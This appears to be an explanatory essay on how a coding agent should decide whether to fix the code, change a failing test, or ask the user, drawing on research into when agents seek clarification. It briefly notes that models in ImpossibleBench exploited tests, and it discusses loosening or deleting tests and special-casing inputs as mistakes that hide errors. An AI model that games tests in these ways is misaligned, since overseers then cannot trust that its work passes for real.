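| 10 | 4 | 0.2 | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | Code | Code | Test |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | Code | Ask | Test |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | Code | Test | Test |

The second row might describe a user who is watching the session and can answer in seconds, and the third a user who has gone home for the night. In the third row, the agent never asks, and at 0.64 it edits the code even though the test is probably obsolete.

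The rule also assumes that the user's answer is right. If users were wrong one time in ten, the expected loss from asking at *p* = 0.64 would rise from 1 to about 1.6, which is still lower than the expected loss from either edit.

People seem to decide whether to ask in roughly this way. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) models the choice with expected regret, the loss someone expects from acting now rather than with full information. For the agent at *p* = 0.64, that is 2.55, the expected loss of the better edit, so asking is worthwhile if the loss from asking is smaller. In one of the paper's experiments, 118 people rated how likely they were to ask before following a request. Some possible mistakes were trivial, such as opening the wrong kitchen cabinet, and others were serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. People were more inclined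 to ask when a mistake would be serious, but having any doubt at all had a much larger effect.

### Is a wrong test edit worse?

Choosing 10 for a wrong test edit and 4 for a wrong code edit makes the agent very reluctant to change the test, so the choice needs defending. The main argument is that a test also guards against later mistakes. If the agent in variant A deletes the late-fee test, the library keeps charging borrowers for the fifth day and no test fails. A later patch could also get the boundary wrong without causing a test failure. A wrong code edit leaves the suite as strong as before, and another test, such as one for printed receipts, may fail and expose the mistake. Hidden mistakes also tend to last, as they did in the chains of requests that Cuadron and Gupta studied.

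On the other hand, a wrong test edit leaves the program's behaviour unchanged, while a wrong code edit in variant B changes what borrowers pay, reverses a deliberate decision, and can break other programs that have adapted to the new behaviour. The code edit also makes the failing test pass, so the suite won't catch this mistake either.

The loss from wrongly editing the test depends on the kind of edit. Deleting the test, or loosening it to accept any fee, removes the check. Changing the expected fee from 0 to 10 keeps a check on day 5, but in variant A that check enforces the wrong fee. A wrong code edit in variant B has a similar result, because the code and the test then agree on the wrong fee. In both cases, a developer who later corrects the function will see a test fail and may put the mistake back. It is therefore reasonable to treat wrongly deleting or loosening a test as much worse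 than a wrong code edit, but the two losses are probably closer when the agent only changes an expected value. If both losses are 4, the agent needs *p* above 0.75 to edit the test.

The asymmetry reverses when a wrong code edit would reach many people or be hard to undo, while the test would be easy to restore. A function in a public package has callers the agent can't see. Code that charges customers or alters a live database can do damage that reverting a commit won't repair. Some tests also protect very little, because other tests cover the same behaviour or they check how the code works rather than what it does. With losses of 2 for the test and 10 for the code, as in the last row of the table, evidence of 5 to 1 is enough to edit the test.

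### Choosing what to ask about

A repair can raise several doubts at once, and a user won't want to answer a question about each. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) works out which questions an agent should ask when it can ask only a few. The paper divides the features of the agent's surroundings into those the agent may change, those it must not change and those it isn't sure about. The agent treats the uncertain ones as off limits until the user says otherwise.

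Most unknown features aren't worth asking about. A feature is worth a question only if the agent's best plan would change it under some combination of answers. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch across a room. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and other routes involve opening a door, with or without moving a box. The robot wouldn't ask about a second door that no good route goes through.

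To choose among the relevant features, the robot considers how much it might regret each question. Let *C* be the set of features the user would really allow it to change, and *u(Q, C)* the value of the best plan it can safely follow after asking about the features in *Q*. The maximum regret of asking about *Q* is

*MR(Q)* = max over *Q′* and *C* of [*u(Q′, C)* − *u(Q, C)*]

where *Q′* is any other set of the same size. The robot asks the question with the smallest maximum regret, which is why the method is called minimax regret.

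Suppose the carpet route takes 5 minutes, opening the door and moving a box takes 8, opening the door and walking round the boxes takes 10, and a slow route that changes nothing takes 20. The robot can ask about one feature.

| Question | Worst case | Time after this question | Time after the best other question | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | Only the door is allowed | 20 | 10 | 10 |
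| Door | Only the carpet is allowed | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Box | Only the carpet is allowed | 20 | 5 | 15 |

The robot should ask about the carpet. If it can ask two questions, it should ask about the carpet and the door, which limits its regret to 2 minutes. Asking about the box is useless unless the robot is also allowed to open the door.

In simulated rooms with ten carpets, Zhang and colleagues' algorithm always found a question as good as the best one from an exhaustive search, and found it faster. A simpler greedy method often did as well when the robot could ask about only a few carpets, but it fell behind as that number grew, until the robot could ask about nearly all of them. In the reported comparisons, the gap was widest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. But the robot knew exactly how its world worked, and it could infer nothing about one carpet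 from the answer about another. Neither condition holds for a coding agent, so it can use the same idea but has no guarantee of finding the best question.

For the late fee, the relevant features are the fee on day 5 and the test that checks it. Changing `< 5` to `<= 5` doesn't affect the error for negative days, so an agent planning that edit doesn't need to ask about it. An agent planning to rewrite the function would have to ask about the error too, so a smaller edit also requires fewer questions.

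Minimax regret doesn't need a value for *p*, but it can't replace the three-way rule. With losses of 10, 4 and 1, asking always has the smallest worst-case regret, so an agent using minimax regret to decide whether to ask would ask about every failing test.

Zhang and colleagues' method assumes that the agent already knows one safe plan and is looking for a better one. A later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers an agent that knows of none. The agent tries to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with the fewest questions on average. An agent in variant B knows of no safe plan if the user has forbidden edits to the tests, because any patch that makes the test pass would break the four-day policy.

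Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, apply a similar test of relevance to coding. Their method is named after the paper, and it keeps a question only if the answer would change what the program does:

1. A model lists possible questions, each with two plausible answers.
2. It discards questions that don't concern the program's required behaviour or that the request already answers. To discard a question as answered, it must cite the text that answers it.
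3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other.
4. It runs all six on the same inputs, at least seven of them, and keeps the question if the two groups reliably give different outputs.
5. It asks the questions one at a time and drops any that earlier answers have settled.

The method would keep a question about whether the fifth day is free, because the answer changes the fee on day 5. It would drop a question about whether to write `<= 5` or `< 6` if every valid input is a whole number, because both versions would then give the same fee. But it would also drop "may I edit the test?", because the answer changes a test file and not the program's output. A coding agent would need a separate check for questions about files and other artefacts.

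When simply told that it could ask questions, GPT-5.5 asked few on 499 small programming tasks, 80 of which needed no clarification. About 59% of its questions were necessary by the benchmark's criteria, but they covered only 15% of the necessary questions. With CONTRA, coverage rose to 37%, while the share of questions that were necessary fell to 50%. The tasks involved writing new functions, so these figures may not carry over to repairing existing code.

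### Experiments with agents that ask

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether asking questions helps agents with repairs. A model shortened each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, removing details such as error messages and code. Agents received the full issue, the short version, or the short version with an instruction to question a simulated user who had the full issue.

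Agents resolved up to 74% more issues when they asked questions than when they had only the short version of the issue. Claude Sonnet 4 used the answers best, reaching 89% of its success rate with the full issue. The simulated user was always available and willing to help, so these results are probably better than they would be with real users.

The agents were much worse at deciding whether to ask. In a second experiment, each agent received either a full or a short issue and could choose whether to ask questions. When told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the short issues and asked needlessly about 8% of the full ones. Telling it that asking was critical to success lowered these figures to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt, while Llama 3.1, when encouraged to ask, did so about nearly every issue, full or short.

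*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test. Each task has three to five gaps, such as a missing value or two contradictory requirements, and an agent usually discovers them only after it starts work. The table gives results for the 150 software engineering tasks. An agent passes a task if any of its three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
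|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% |

The pass rates are so low partly because an agent has to resolve every gap. An agent with a 35% chance of asking about each of four gaps would ask about all four only 1.5% of the time. The benchmark also excludes any gap that an agent could fill by searching the project or guessing. Failing tests are often easier because the project contains the answer, as it does in both late-fee variants. Stronger models have since replaced the four models tested, and the researchers showed that training can improve a smaller model's judgement.

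When an agent asks also matters. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removed information from tasks and supplied it at different points while agents worked. On repair tasks that lacked a constraint, the success rate was 0.81 when the agent received the constraint a tenth of the way through, the same as with the complete request. It fell to 0.68 when the constraint arrived nine-tenths of the way through, and to 0.56 when it never arrived. These numbers are rough because the study had only 18 repair tasks across all kinds of missing information. In a separate set of office tasks, two models asked their first question about halfway through on average, and a third never asked.

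An agent should investigate before it asks, though. In *Ambig-SWE*, the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first, then asked roughly four questions and learned about as much as Qwen did from six. In a database version of HiL-Bench, Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. The best time to ask is probably after diagnosing the problem and before making the first edit.

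Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) trained a small model to ask for information that affects success and that a user can provide. A user can share an error message, for example, but may not know the order in which the program's internal components run. An agent using this model resolved 36.8% of incomplete issues with an average of 3.0 questions, while the same agent using GPT-5's questions resolved 35.6% with 5.1. Without questions, it resolved 22.4%. When the small model was trained without the reward for answerable questions, the rate fell to 24.4%, which removed nearly all the benefit of asking.

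How well asking works also depends on the user. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found that agents building new software did noticeably better with some kinds of simulated user than with others, and that better questions didn't always produce a better statement of requirements. For bug fixes, Kim and colleagues recommend that users state the desired behaviour and that tools ask targeted questions before the agent starts. If a test is failing, one such question might be "How many free days should borrowers get?"

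### A procedure for a failing test

These findings fit together into a procedure of six steps:

1. **Record the baseline.** Run the test suite, note which tests pass, and keep a runnable copy of the old code. Check for edits that the user hasn't committed.
2. **Diagnose the failure.** Rerun the test, read the message, find the commit that started the failure, and compare the test with the documentation and related tests. Don't edit anything yet.
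3. **Choose.** Estimate *p* and the three losses, then edit the code, edit the test or ask.
4. **Make the smallest adequate code change,** if the code is wrong. "Adequate" excludes special-casing the tested input.
5. **Compare behaviour.** Rerun the suite, then run the old and new code on the same inputs, including unusual ones such as −1, and account for every difference.
6. **Put any test edit in a separate commit.** Explain which evidence shows that the test was obsolete and what the test now checks.

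In variant A, the documentation gives five free days, so the agent changes `< 5` to `<= 5`, confirms that only the result for day 5 has changed and leaves the test alone. In variant B, the agent leaves the function alone, changes the expected fee in the test to 10 and cites the commit that shortened the free period.

If the evidence is mixed, the agent should ask the user and include what it found. It might write, "The test expects five free days, but the latest commit changed the limit to four. Was that intended?" A user who knows the library's policy can answer that without reading any code. If the agent only asked "How should I handle this test?", the user would have to diagnose the failure themselves.

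The last step makes a wrong test edit less harmful, because a reviewer can see a separate test edit at once and reject it without losing the code change. If this cut the loss from 10 to 5, the agent could edit the test when *p* is above 0.8 instead of 0.9.

When nobody is available to answer, the agent can leave the test failing and report what it found. Users should tell the agent that this is acceptable, since some models in ImpossibleBench exploited tests much less often when they could flag a task for a human. The procedure as a whole is untested, though some evidence supports most of its steps.

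### Objections to the rule

The rule depends on *p*, and agents may estimate it badly. If an agent rates evidence at 40 to 1 when it should be 20 to 1, it puts *p* at 0.93 instead of 0.88 and edits a test when it should have asked. An agent's own impression of whether code is correct deserves very little weight. In Cuadron and Gupta's review experiment, agents were right 53% of the time, which gives odds of only about 1.1 to 1 (0.53/0.47) and would raise *p* from 0.26 to 0.28 at most. A commit message or a line of documentation is better evidence, and a person can check it.

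Some evidence suggests that agents can judge when they need help. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) used a separate agent to detect missing information. This raised the success rate on incomplete issues from 61.2% to 69.4%, and the system asked less on simple tasks and more on complex ones. But when Fang and colleagues tried the same approach on their own tasks with four models, it covered only 24% of the necessary questions on average.

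*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) separates an agent's confidence in an action from its uncertainty about the request, and reports that this improves decisions about when to ask. The distinction suggests one reason why confidence can mislead, since an agent can be certain that `<= 5` will make the late-fee test pass without knowing whether the library wants a fifth free day. Only uncertainty about the request belongs in *p*. Until agents estimate it well, a cruder version of the rule may be safer, in which they edit an existing test only if a written source or a deliberate commit contradicts it.

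An agent that keeps asking questions could defeat the purpose of delegating the work. The rule accounts for this by counting the interruption and any delay against asking. It also shouldn't produce many questions if the agent investigates first, because reading a commit is much less disruptive than interrupting a person. An agent with several doubtful tests can ask about them in one message and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. If a guess would be easy to reverse, the agent can act on it and state the assumption in its report.

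Some users want agents to update tests freely, for example in a prototype whose behaviour changes every day. That permission lowers the loss from a wrong test edit, perhaps from 10 to 2, so the agent can edit the test whenever *p* is above 0.5. But it doesn't make the test more likely to be obsolete. In variant A, the documentation still specifies five free days, so the agent should still correct the function. If a user says "the code is right, so update the tests", that raises *p*. The agent can then edit the tests right away, though it should mention any documentation that conflicts with the code.
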